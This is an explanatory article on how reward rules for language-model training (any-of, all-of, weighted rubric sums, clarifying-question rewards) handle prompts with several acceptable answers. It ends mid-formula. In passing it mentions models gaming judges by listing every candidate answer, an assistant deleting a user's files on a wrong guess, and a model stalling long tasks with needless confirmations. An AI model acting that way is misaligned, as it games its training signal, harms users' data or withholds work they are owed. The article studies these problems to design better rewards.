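# Reward modelling for prompts with several acceptable responses

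## How helpfulness is scored in training, and which prompts have several acceptable responses

When developers train a language model, they use reward modelling to turn a judgement about how good a response is into a number. They then train the model further so that its responses earn higher numbers. Developers use this method to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions, so in practice a helpful response is defined as one that scores well during training.

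The method is simplest when a prompt has one right response. Many prompts don't. Consider "Write a haiku or a limerick about rain", and suppose that a model comes back with five different responses:

- a good haiku
- a good limerick
- a good haiku followed by a good limerick
- a bad haiku followed by a bad limerick, with the syllables miscounted and the rhymes missing
- a paragraph of prose about how raindrops form

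The prose should score at or near the bottom, but the other responses are harder to rank. Because the user wrote "or", the good haiku alone does everything the user asked for, and so does the good limerick. The response with both good poems might deserve the highest score because it offers an extra poem, or it might count as a small failure because a user who wanted one poem for a card now has to choose. The two bad poems should score below the good haiku, but a checklist with the items "contains a haiku" and "contains a limerick" could give the bad poems two ticks and the good haiku one.

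The acceptable set for a prompt is all the responses that would serve the user, however much they differ. In a disjunctive prompt, such as the rain prompt, any one of several options meets the request. An any-of rule gives full reward to a response that meets at least one option, while an all-of rule gives reward only to a response that meets every option. A weighted sum gives each option a fixed share of the reward, so the good haiku might earn half the reward.

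### Where the number comes from

Developers get scores from comparisons between responses, from stored answers or from checklists. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a study of how well training tolerates faulty rewards, describes the difficulty, common to all three methods, of deciding "what you reward and how much".

Comparisons work like this. A model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person or another model marks one of them as better. The result is a preference pair, with one response labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Developers collect a large number of such pairs and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *REWARDBENCH 2*, give the usual recipe, which rests on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.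 If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The formula's prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the reward model gives the good haiku 2 and the prose paragraph 0, the predicted probability that a rater would pick the haiku is 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 88%. If the good limerick also scores 2, the prediction for haiku against limerick is 50%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual labels more probable. The penalty for each pair is log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))). With a two-point gap, this is about 0.13 when the label agrees with the scores and 2.13 when it contradicts them, so a label that contradicts the scores changes the reward model more.

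A lot of information is lost on the way to that one number. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback) lists reducing people's many-dimensional preferences to a single score among the ways practice departs from theory. The label itself also carries little information. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that one can work out which of two responses is better from marks on separate criteria, but can't work out which criteria each response met from knowing which is better. If a rater prefers the two good poems to the good haiku, the label is the same whether the rater found the limerick funny, likes longer responses, or misread "or" as "and".

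A reward model can also give different scores to equally correct responses. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) used a reward model built on the language model Qwen3-32B to score several answers to "What is the capital of Italy?" The bare answer "Rome" scored highest. "It is Rome" and "Rome, also known as The Eternal City" scored lower, though both are correct. This is one question and one reward model, and favouring brevity is defensible, but training on those scores would push a model towards the bare answer.

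For mathematics and programming, developers often don't need a reward model. They store the correct answer or answers to each prompt in an answer key, and a program checks whether the response matches. For code, the program runs tests. A response that passes earns 1 and any other response earns 0. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It works well for prompts like "What is 17 times 6?", but it doesn't work for the rain prompt because no answer key could list every good haiku.

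For prompts of that sort, developers increasingly write a rubric, which is a checklist of criteria specific to the prompt, and have a language model grade the response against it. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of roughly 40,000 medical and science prompts, working from a reference answer. Each criterion had a label, such as "Essential" or "Optional", that determined its weight. In one version, the judge marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was calculated from a weighted sum of the marks. In another, the judge read the whole checklist and gave one overall rating. The paper also notes that an answer key is equivalent to a rubric with one criterion.

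*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) describes training on rubrics as increasingly the default for open-ended tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the models' developers kept simple rule-based checkers for tasks that are easy to verify, dropped conventional reward models, and used rubrics with a judging model for the rest. The model being trained also acts as the judge.

A developer who uses a rubric has to commit to an interpretation early. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a reward has to fix what counts as success for each prompt, and that preference data and generic judges leave this implicit. The paper's system writes the rubric from the prompt alone, before the model in training has produced anything. For the rain prompt, whoever or whatever writes the rubric must therefore decide whether "a haiku or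 a limerick" is one criterion or two. The wording of the criteria matters as much as their weights. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) stresses that rubrics are written in ordinary language, so their ambiguities carry over into the training.

### From scores to a changed model

Researchers call the language model in training the policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries different responses, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Gunjal and colleagues used a typical training loop. For each prompt, the policy, a model with 7 billion parameters, wrote 16 responses, and a judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, scored each one. The GRPO algorithm then compared each score with the average for that prompt and adjusted the policy to make above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely. On a test of 1,000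 medical conversations, the policy scored 0.08 before training. The best rubric version, in which the judge gave one overall rating, raised its score to 0.32, compared with 0.24 for an off-the-shelf version of the same model that already followed instructions.

The five rain responses show why the choice of rule matters. Suppose the judge can tell good poems from bad and applies an any-of rule. The good haiku, the good limerick and the pair of good poems each score 1, while the bad poems and the prose score 0. The average is 0.6, so training pushes the policy towards all three good responses. Under an all-of rule, only the pair of good poems scores 1, and the average drops to 0.2. The good haiku now scores 0, the same as the prose about raindrops. That is below the average, so training would push the policy away from the haiku even though it is exactly what the user asked for. After many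 such prompts, the model would probably write both poems whenever a prompt contains the word "or".

Developers usually add a penalty to limit how far training moves the policy from the model it started as, called the reference. In the standard objective, as Shan and Shao write it, training maximises the policy's expected reward minus β · KL(policy‖reference). The KL term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy from straying too far from the reference in pursuit of reward, and it also affects which of several equally rewarded responses the policy ends up favouring.

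### Five kinds of prompt

The rain prompt is an example of only one way a prompt can have several acceptable responses, and some similar-looking prompts need the opposite treatment.

Some prompts have several correct answers, and a response needs to give only one. "Name a colour of the rainbow" has seven, though the prompt does not list them. Malik and colleagues use it in a benchmark to test whether reward models give equally good answers equal scores. Requests for advice often have several acceptable responses too. The rubrics in *TutorCaseBench* (2026), a test of AI tutors, list different sound ways of helping the same struggling student, and a response succeeds if it follows at least one of them.

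Other prompts, such as the rain prompt, state the alternatives with an "or". The user has listed the acceptable options, which should make the rubric easier to write. But the list may also tempt the rubric's writer to make each option a separate checklist item.

An ambiguous question has several readings, each with its own answer. The answer to "What is the capital of Georgia?" is Tbilisi if the user means the country and Atlanta if they mean the American state. Disjunctive prompts look similar, but a user who sends the rain prompt would be happy with either poem. A user who asks about Georgia probably wants one particular answer and has not said which, so a response that picks one reading may be useless to them. The response could instead give both capitals or ask which Georgia the user means. With other ambiguous requests, a wrong guess can do more harm than wasting a reply. A version of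 the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025).

Any one of the seven colours is a correct response to "Name a colour of the rainbow". But "List the colours of the rainbow" is a request for the full list, so "red" alone is a failure.

By contrast, some prompts have several requirements that a response must meet together, such as "Write a haiku about rain, in French, without using the word for rain." A French haiku that uses the forbidden word fails the request, even if it is otherwise good. Prompts like this are common in real use and hard for models. *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with several constraints at once, found that models had trouble meeting the constraints jointly. They broke constraints from early in a conversation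 no more often than recent ones, and ten-turn conversations were no harder than four-turn ones. Lenient scoring is a danger with such prompts because, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains, a weighted sum allows a response to miss a critical criterion and make up the lost reward on easier ones.

Which kinds of prompt need the any-of rule, which need the all-of rule, and can the training signal distinguish them? The choice of rule looks manageable, at least at the extremes. The any-of rule seems to suit "Name a colour" and "a haiku or a limerick", while the all-of rule seems to suit the full list and the joint requirements. Neither rule fits the ambiguous question well. A single answer may miss what the user meant, but requiring an answer to every reading would rule out a short clarifying question, which might serve the user best.

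Changing "or" to "and" in the prompt "Write a haiku or a limerick about rain" means that a response must contain both poems instead of either one. A careless rubric for either version would list the same two criteria, "contains a haiku" and "contains a limerick", and a program that adds up the ticks would treat the two prompts identically. A judge that sees the prompt and the whole checklist at once might account for the "or". Gunjal and colleagues found that this kind of judging worked better overall, but their experiments were not designed to test whether it handles this distinction.

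Judging instructions that suit prompts with one right answer can also work badly on prompts with several. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026) prints the prompt for a judge that has no answer key and has to work out the correct answer itself. The judge must accept equivalent wordings but reject a response that mentions a correct answer and also gives conflicting ones. This is sensible for a question with one right answer, since a model could otherwise list every candidate and collect the reward. On the Georgia question, however, the same judge might reject a response that gives Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the state, because it would treat the two answers as conflicting, though that response is probably the most useful one.

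Even a judge that reads the prompt carefully can go wrong, because the wording doesn't always make clear what the user wants. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, gives the example of a user who asks for "a word that means happy". Anthropic suggests that this user may well want several words to choose from, even though the request is literally for one.

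## Whether the user wants one option, all of them or a question back

The right scoring rule depends on what the user is asking for, and the word "or" indicates this less reliably than it seems to. Philosophers have long debated commands that contain it.

### What a request with "or" asks for

In 1941 the philosopher Alf Ross pointed out that commands don't follow the ordinary logic of "or", in which "A" always implies "A or B". If you posted a letter, it is true that you posted it or burned it. But if your boss tells you to post a letter, you can't conclude that you've also been told to post it or burn it, because burning it would then count as obeying.

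Aloni and Ciardelli, in *A logical account of free choice imperatives*, trace the puzzle to the natural assumption that the meaning of a command is just what would count as obeying it. On that assumption, Ross's inference from "Post this letter" to "Post this letter or burn it" should work, since anyone who posts the letter has also posted it or burned it. The inference fails because the second command also gives the hearer permission to burn the letter. Aloni and Ciardelli also discuss Frank Veltman's example of one doctor who tells a patient "Drink milk or apple juice" and another who says "Don't drink milk." The patient could obey both by drinking apple juice, yet the doctors clearly disagree, which makes sense if the first doctor's advice included permission to drink milk.

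Philosophers call this effect free choice. Georg Henrik von Wright and Hans Kamp studied it in permissions such as "You may have tea or coffee", which lets the hearer choose either. Free choice is hard to fit into standard logic. Goldstein (2019), in *Free choice and homogeneity*, sets out Kamp's argument. Suppose you may have tea. Having tea implies having tea or coffee, so by the usual rules you may have tea or coffee. By free choice, you may therefore have coffee. The same steps would turn permission to do one thing into permission to do anything, so a theory that keeps free choice has to give up one of the usual rules.

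Aloni and Ciardelli's solution is to look at the set of actions that a command leaves open. Every action in the set has to comply with the command, and for each option the command names, the set has to contain an action that takes that option without the others. Their example is "To get credit for the course, write a paper or give a presentation." A student who hears this can conclude that a paper alone is enough.

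These requirements can also test a scoring rule, if they are applied to the responses that earn full reward instead of the permitted actions. For the rain prompt, the any-of rule passes. The all-of rule fails because it fully rewards only the pair of poems. The pair complies with the request, but the user also allowed a single poem. A rule that fully rewards only haikus fails in a similar way, because it denies full reward to the limerick. The top-scoring responses satisfy the user under all three rules, so finding these failures requires checking whether each option can earn full reward by itself.

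A prompt can offer options without listing them. Aloni, in *On choice-offering imperatives*, treats "Take any card!" like a command with "or", where each card is an option. "Name a colour of the rainbow" works the same way.

But some uses of "or" don't offer a choice. Aloni follows Lennart Åquist, who in 1965 distinguished commands that offer a choice from commands that only present alternatives. If "Post this letter or burn it!" only presents alternatives, the speaker can add "Do not burn the letter!" without contradiction. Similarly, a user who can't remember which sheet has a duplicate might write "Delete the duplicate entry in the January sheet or the February sheet". *Free choice and other reasons for disjunctions* argues that "or" marks alternatives that depend on some further distinction, and that free choice arises when the distinction is what the hearer prefers. In the spreadsheet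 request, the distinction is where the duplicate is. An any-of rule would reward an assistant for deleting a good entry from the wrong sheet, when it should have checked both sheets first.

Under negation, "or" can rule out every option. Aloni and Ciardelli point out that someone who hears "Do not post or burn this letter" can infer that they must not post it. Similarly, a user who writes "Write a poem without rhyme or metaphor" is asking for a poem that avoids both, so the prompt needs an all-of rule. A script that applied the any-of rule to every prompt containing "or" would get this one wrong.

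### Picking, covering or asking

When a question is ambiguous, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", the model has to work out whether the user means the country or the US state, rather than choosing either one freely.

Suppose the model puts the chance that the user means the country at 70% and the chance that they mean the state at 30%. Count a response as worth 1 if the user immediately gets the answer they wanted and 0 if they don't get it. The model can then do one of three things:

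- Pick the likelier reading and answer "Tbilisi". This is worth 0.7 on average.
- Cover both readings and answer "Tbilisi for the country, Atlanta for the state". This is worth 1 − r, where r is the reader's cost of going through an answer they didn't need.
- Ask which Georgia the user means. This is worth 1 − d, where d is the cost of the delay.

Picking the likelier reading loses 0.3 compared with a perfect response, covering every reading loses r, and asking the user loses d. The best choice is the one that loses least, so picking is best when r and d are both above 0.3. More generally, picking loses 1 − p, where p is the probability of the likelier reading.

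The costs below are invented, but they show how the best choice can change while the ambiguity stays the same.

| Request | Loss from picking | Loss from covering | Loss from asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the capital of Georgia?" | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 | Cover |
| "Write me a ten-page report on Georgia" | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | Ask |
| The capital question, after several messages about flights to Tbilisi | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.20 | Pick |
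| "Write a haiku or a limerick about rain" | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | Pick |

The result for the rain prompt is correct. Either poem satisfies the user, so picking one loses nothing, and adding another poem or a question would not improve the response.

A wrong guess on a real request can also do harm. If that harm is h and the guess is right with probability p, the expected loss from picking one option is (1 − p)(1 + h). For example, an assistant might be 95% sure that "clean up my desktop" means deleting the files. If wrongly deleting them does harm of 10, the expected loss is 0.05 × 11, or 0.55, and asking is much better.

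Guessing looks better, however, when a mistake is easy to correct. A user who wanted Atlanta and gets "Tbilisi" will notice and ask again. If the loss from the wasted exchange is 0.4 instead of the full 1, the expected loss from guessing is only 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.12, compared with 0.20 for asking in the table. But this only works if the user notices the mistake. Someone who gets a sales forecast for the wrong financial year may not, unless the response states which year it assumed.

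When a prompt has more than two readings, the model can also answer some and leave out others. An extra answer is worth including if the probability that the user meant that reading is greater than the penalty for making every user read more. Suppose three readings have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and the penalty is 0.1 for each answer after the first. One answer scores 0.70, two score 0.85 and three score 0.80, so the model should give two.

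Sometimes a response can cover both readings of a question without any drawback. Aloni notes that "Do you want coffee or tea?" can be a yes-or-no question or a question about which drink. "Is the museum open on Saturday or Sunday?" has the same two readings, and "Yes, but only on Saturday" answers both.

### Why raters may undervalue a question

Training on preference pairs may teach models to guess when asking would be better. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect this is because raters usually judge one turn at a time. A direct answer looks complete at that point, while the benefit of a question appears only after the user replies.

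Suppose ten raters see a prompt asking for the capital of Georgia and compare the replies "Tbilisi" and "Do you mean the country or the American state?" Seven of them have the country in mind, so they choose "Tbilisi" because the clarifying question would only delay a correct answer. Even if the other three all prefer the question, the guess wins by seven votes to three. A reward model that fits these votes exactly, using the Bradley–Terry formula, scores the guess higher by log(7/3), or about 0.85. But the question would have got all ten raters the answer they wanted, and the guess satisfies only seven. If a wanted answer is worth 1 and the delay subtracts 0.2, the question is worth 0.8 and the guess averages 0.7, so the reward model ranks them in the wrong order.

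Zhang and colleagues address this by continuing the conversation before judging the response. They used factual questions that people had typed into Google. When a question had several readings, annotators had recorded several answers, and each answer stood for one user. If the model asked a clarifying question, a second model replied as each user, and the first model's system then gave that user a final answer. The clarifying question's score was the share of users who got the answer they expected. A direct answer's score was the share of users whose expected answer it matched. Ties went to the direct answer, to discourage unnecessary questions.

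They turned these scores into preference pairs and trained three base models on them. They also trained versions on pairs ranked by an off-the-shelf reward model, itself trained on more than 3.8 million single-turn preferences. Of the 1,960 test questions, 1,172 were ambiguous. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of the system's answers that were right with the share of the recorded answers it found.

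| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always ask, trained on examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always ask, then trained on single-turn preferences | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always ask, then trained on later outcomes | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Judging by later outcomes beat single-turn judging by 4 to 6 points for every base model. With Llama 3, training with the single-turn reward model produced slightly worse questions than no preference training. This supports the idea that single-turn judgements are bad at identifying useful questions. It is weaker evidence that single-turn judgements make models ask too rarely, because all the systems in this comparison asked a question every time.

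The gains on unambiguous questions are puzzling because there was nothing to clarify. With Llama 2, the score on those questions was 25.4 for direct answers and 38.3 for the best system that always asked. Zhang and colleagues conclude that questions can help a model find the right answer even when the request is clear. Alternatively, the simulated users, who knew the answer they were supposed to want, may have given hints. The experiment excluded replies that contained the answer, but a reply can narrow down the possible answers without stating the correct one.

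Knowing when to ask is harder. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version that could either ask or answer. With Llama 2, it responded to about 56% of questions with a question of its own, and its F1 was 24.3, well below the 32.8 of the version that always asked. Its decisions matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random decisions at the same rate. It was better at identifying clear questions that it could answer correctly straight away, at 61.9% against 55.4%.

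The scoring rule may partly explain the tendency to ask. It counts each recorded answer as one user, so when a question has two recorded answers, a reading that 5% of users intend gets the same weight as one that 50% intend. Delay counts against asking only in a tie, so d in the calculation above is close to zero.

### Later experiments on asking and covering

*SpeakRL* (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward both when a model asks a question and what it asks. The model learned to separate its private reasoning about uncertainty from the question it puts to the user. *SpeakRL* reports that the trained models completed more tasks in shorter conversations. Asking a question at the start adds a turn, but a wrong guess can add several, so asking may delay the user less than it seems to.

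*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes CIGAsk, a method that rewards a question for the information it gains and adds a bonus linked to whether the query is ambiguous. With only the information reward, the model asked useful questions but rarely asked. With only the bonus, it caught more of the ambiguous queries but asked less productive questions. With both, a model with 7 billion parameters reached an F1 of 0.795 on PACIFIC, a benchmark of conversations about financial documents, which was the best result reported on it. The bonus needs human labels saying which queries are ambiguous, so the model learns the labellers' idea of what counts as unclear. The simulated users were also cooperative and answered accurately, whereas real users may ignore or misunderstand a question, which would make asking less useful.

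An untrained model can ask questions more often when they aren't needed than when they are. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) studied conversations in which it may be unclear what a phrase refers to. Before training, the model asked a question in 51.9% of the conversations that didn't need one, but in only 26.1% of the ambiguous ones. After training, one version asked in every ambiguous conversation and in none of the others, and it stopped after the right number of questions 98% of the time.

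Reinforcement learning sometimes weakened the model's ability to ask enough clarifying questions. In one run with the GRPO algorithm, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training conversations. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the conversations that needed two or three. A model trained with ArCHer, another reinforcement-learning method, earned an overall reward close to that of a model trained only on examples. But when a conversation needed three questions, the ArCHer model answered at the right point 34.2% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the model trained only on examples. Total reward can therefore hide poor performance on the conversations that need the most clarification.

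Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, instead trained models to write one response that lists the possible interpretations, each with its own answer. For ambiguous requests the reward is recall, the share of valid answers that the response includes. On the Georgia question, "Tbilisi" alone would earn one half and both capitals would earn 1. For unambiguous requests the reward is precision, the share of the response's answers that are valid. If the question is "What is the capital of France?", adding a second city to "Paris" would cut the reward from 1 to one half.

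The reward needs both recall and precision, because a model rewarded only for recall could list every answer it could think of without penalty, and one rewarded only for precision could give its safest answer and leave out the rest. On conversational questions and on translating requests into formal queries, Saparina and Lapata's models covered more of the valid answers than the baselines did. Human evaluators confirmed that the listed interpretations explained the answers. The training data needs only several valid answers for each prompt, with no example questions or simulated users, so it is cheaper to collect than data for training models to ask questions.

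A recall reward also gives an unlikely reading as much credit as a likely one, and doesn't account for how long the list takes to read. That is fine for two capitals, but for a request with eight readings, most of them far-fetched, it would push the model towards a response that few users would want to read.

### What developers tell their models to do

Despite this research, *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes clarifying behaviour as still scarce in practice. Developers do have written policies on it.

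Anthropic wants Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". If a user asks for "a word that means happy", giving just one word may be too literal. Anthropic's example of being too liberal is rewriting an essay's content when the user only asked for better flow. Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation, avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and "ask for clarification in cases of genuine ambiguity".

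A user who asks for a haiku or a limerick gives the model a free choice, but someone who asks for a word that means "happy" probably wants to choose for themselves. "Content", "elated" and "cheerful" suit different sentences, and only the user knows which sentence the word is for. Five words take a few seconds to read, so r is tiny. A strict any-of rule would give "glad" full reward, so the model would have no incentive to offer more words.

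OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) puts more weight on the harm a mistake would do. When the user's intent is unclear, it calls for "a robust answer or a safe guess", with stated assumptions and clarifying questions where appropriate, but no trivial questions. When the model is taking actions, it should lean towards caution and limit irreversible harm. In one example, a user wants old promotional emails deleted, and the recommended response offers to archive them instead and checks whether that sounds right. Archiving reduces h, because the user can get the emails back if the assistant has misunderstood.

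OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and made faithfulness to human intent its foundation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared the two versions and found them similar in substance. In thezvi's summary, the model should address the possible meanings of an ambiguous question if it can, and ask for clarification as needed. In the new version, OpenAI criticises models that follow instructions only literally, but also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

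The new examples make it clearer when OpenAI wants the model to ask and when it can assume. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes one in which the model is helping a user compare job offers. It can assume that the user still cares about predictable hours, which they mentioned earlier, provided it states the assumption and lets them correct it. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports another, in which a user has told the model to stop them from buying sweets on impulse. The model should check before ordering that user a chocolate fondant, but it should order cupcakes for their child's class without asking. The instruction could be read as covering the cupcakes too, but the chance that the user meant that is too small to justify a question.

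OpenAI's guide for developers who use GPT-6.2 Astra, a model it released in November 2026, puts more weight on continuing without asking. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, the suggested prompts tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and continue. It should stop if the scope changes significantly, if it is blocked or if the user has to make a decision, and it should check before doing anything irreversible. The guide also describes a tool that lets the model ask a question while it continues with whatever doesn't depend on the answer, so asking delays less of the work.

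The guide gives this advice because, it says, Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear, which can hold up a long task. So a model can ask too few questions in one setting and pause too often in another. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated document.

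Anthropic and OpenAI would probably agree on most ordinary requests. OpenAI's rules are easier to turn into a rubric than Anthropic's "genuine ambiguity" standard, which leaves more to the judge's discretion. Under OpenAI's rules, a judge can check whether a response stated its assumption or took an irreversible step.

### One committed answer or several

Committing to one answer makes the most sense when the response will be used as it stands. A program that expects one value can't process two, and an assistant shouldn't book two hotels just because it is unsure which one the user prefers. People also delegate choices because they don't want to make them, and someone who asks for a restaurant recommendation and gets eight still has to choose.

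Offering several options is better when the choice depends on something only the user knows, especially taste. It also shows the user that there was a choice to make. Saparina and Lapata point out that models often commit to an interpretation silently, which frustrates users and can be dangerous if the interpretation is wrong. A user will quickly notice that a report is about the wrong Georgia, but may never learn that a medical answer was based on a different reading of their question.

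For short answers, putting the most likely meaning first can remove much of the conflict. A model asked for the capital of Georgia could answer, "Tbilisi, if you mean the country. The capital of the American state is Atlanta." The 70% of users who meant the country can stop after the first sentence. If having to read the second sentence carries a penalty of 0.1, the average penalty is 0.03, because only the other 30% need to read it. Putting Atlanta first would raise the average to 0.07. A reward that checks only whether both capitals appear would score the two responses equally.

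## The arithmetic of rewarding any one option, all options or a share of them

To use any of these rules in training, a developer has to turn it into a formula. Suppose a model responds to the rain prompt by attempting both poems. Its haikus are good 80% of the time and its limericks 50% of the time, and the success of one poem has no bearing on the other. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances that a response meets each option, the average reward over many responses is:

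- any-of: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)
- all-of: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
- weighted sum: w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, where the weights add up to 1

The any-of formula is 1 minus the probability that every option is bad. Both poems are bad with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, so at least one is good with probability 0.90. Both are good with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. With equal weights, the weighted sum is the average of 0.8 and 0.5, which is 0.65.

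Now suppose that training raises the limericks from 0.5 to 0.6, or else raises the haikus from 0.8 to 0.9.

| Rule | Reward at the start | Gain from better limericks | Gain from better haikus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-of | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| All-of | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Improving the limericks raises the average reward four times as much under the all-of rule as under the any-of rule. A good limerick changes the reward only when the haiku is bad under any-of (20% of responses), and only when the haiku is good under all-of (80%).

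### What each rule gives the model a reason to improve

The general pattern comes from differentiating each formula with respect to pᵢ, the chance of meeting option i. The gain per unit of improvement is:

- any-of: the product of (1 − pⱼ) over all the other options, which is the chance that they all fail
- all-of: the product of pⱼ over all the other options, which is the chance that they all succeed
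- weighted sum: wᵢ, whatever the other options do

The any-of rule therefore favours whatever the model already does well. With haikus at 0.8 and limericks at 0.5, improving the haikus raises the reward by 0.5 per unit, and improving the limericks raises it by 0.2. If the haikus reach 0.95, the figure for limericks falls to 0.05. That's fine for a user who would be happy with either poem. The all-of rule favours the weakest option, which suits a request that fails if any part of it is missing.

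But the any-of rule can also teach a model to write more than the user asked for. A model that writes only a haiku earns 0.8 on average, and adding a limerick raises this to 0.9. In the earlier cost table, reading an unwanted poem lowers the user's benefit by 0.05, so the limerick is still worth adding. Once 90% of the haikus are good, the limerick adds only 0.05, which leaves the user no net benefit. A reward that leaves out the burden of reading would still encourage the second poem.

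A different problem with long checklists is that the all-of and any-of rules can each give every response the same score. Suppose a rubric has ten independent criteria and the model meets each one half the time. Under the all-of rule, only one response in 1,024 earns any reward on average. If the model writes 16 responses to a prompt, as in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, there is a 98% chance that all 16 score 0. Under the any-of rule, there is a 98% chance that all 16 score 1. When all the scores match, GRPO gets no training signal, because no response is above or below the average.

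A weighted sum still separates a response that meets six criteria from one that meets five. Developers can combine it with an all-of rule to make it harder for easy criteria to offset a missed essential one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, which uses all-of within groups of criteria and a weighted sum across the groups. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) instead describes a gate that cuts the weighted sum to zero if the response fails any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two or more of them.

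### Scores between 0 and 1

So far each poem has been either good or bad. If a judge gives marks for quality instead, the reward is usually the maximum mark for any-of and the minimum mark for all-of. If the haiku gets 0.8 and the limerick 0.5, the any-of reward is 0.8 and the all-of reward is 0.5, compared with 0.90 and 0.40 from the probability formulas.

The maximum makes more sense when the marks measure quality, because a haiku that scores 8 out of 10 and a limerick that scores 5 don't together make a poem that scores 9. The probability formula is better when 0.8 is the judge's confidence that the haiku passes, since a second poem that might pass raises the chance that at least one does. When every mark is 0 or 1, the two formulas give the same reward for each response.

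*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) uses the maximum and minimum to score goals that an agent should reach quickly. For the goal "reach A now or B at the next step", with a discount of 0.9 for the delay, an agent scores 1 if it reaches A immediately, 0.9 if it misses A but reaches B on time, and 0 if it does neither.

One weakness of the maximum and minimum is that only one mark counts at a time. If the haiku scores 0.8 and the limerick 0.5, improving the limerick to 0.7 doesn't change the maximum. *sLTN* (2026), a paper on combining logic with neural networks, lists this among the ways a formula can give a poor learning signal. The product has a different weakness, since one low mark shrinks the benefit of improving the others. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) points out that shrinking signals matter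 less for "or", since only one input has to be true. In *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017), the product consistently beat the minimum as a version of "and" on 20 symbolic problems.

These papers study systems that differentiate directly through the logical formula. Reinforcement learning on judged responses trains the policy only on the final score, so the papers' results help explain the incentives but don't predict which formula will train a better language model.

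Graded marks also complicate the weighted sum. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that equally weighted criteria can have unequal effects even when the judge correctly separates met from unmet criteria. For example, a judge might raise its mark from 0.1 to 0.9 when a haiku appears but only from 0.4 to 0.6 when a limerick does. If each criterion has a weight of 0.5, the haiku adds 0.4 to the reward and the limerick adds 0.1. Rounding each mark to 0 or 1 fixes this but produces many ties.

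### When the options are not independent

The 0.90 in the running example depends on the model writing both poems. Suppose it writes only one, choosing a haiku with probability q. Its average any-of reward is then 0.8q + 0.5(1 − q). This is highest when the model always writes a haiku, at 0.8. Its all-of reward is 0 for every q.

Putting overall success rates into the formula for independent successes gives the wrong answer. If the model chooses each form half the time, 40% of its responses contain a good haiku and 25% contain a good limerick. The formula gives 1 − 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.55, but the true any-of reward is 0.65 because no response contains both. Developers can avoid this mistake by applying the rule to each response and then averaging the rewards.

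Successes can also be positively correlated, for instance if some topics are easy to write about in any form. If we know only that 80% of responses contain a good haiku and 50% a good limerick, the any-of reward could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1, and the all-of reward anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. The equal-weight sum is 0.65 in every case.

Sometimes one criterion only makes sense if another is met. "The limerick breaks the rhyme scheme" is a fair reason to take marks off a limerick, but it shouldn't count against a haiku. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, adjust the judge's score for each criterion according to the criteria it depends on. With one such parent criterion, the adjusted score is

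q = p × (q_parent + (1 − q_parent) × λ)

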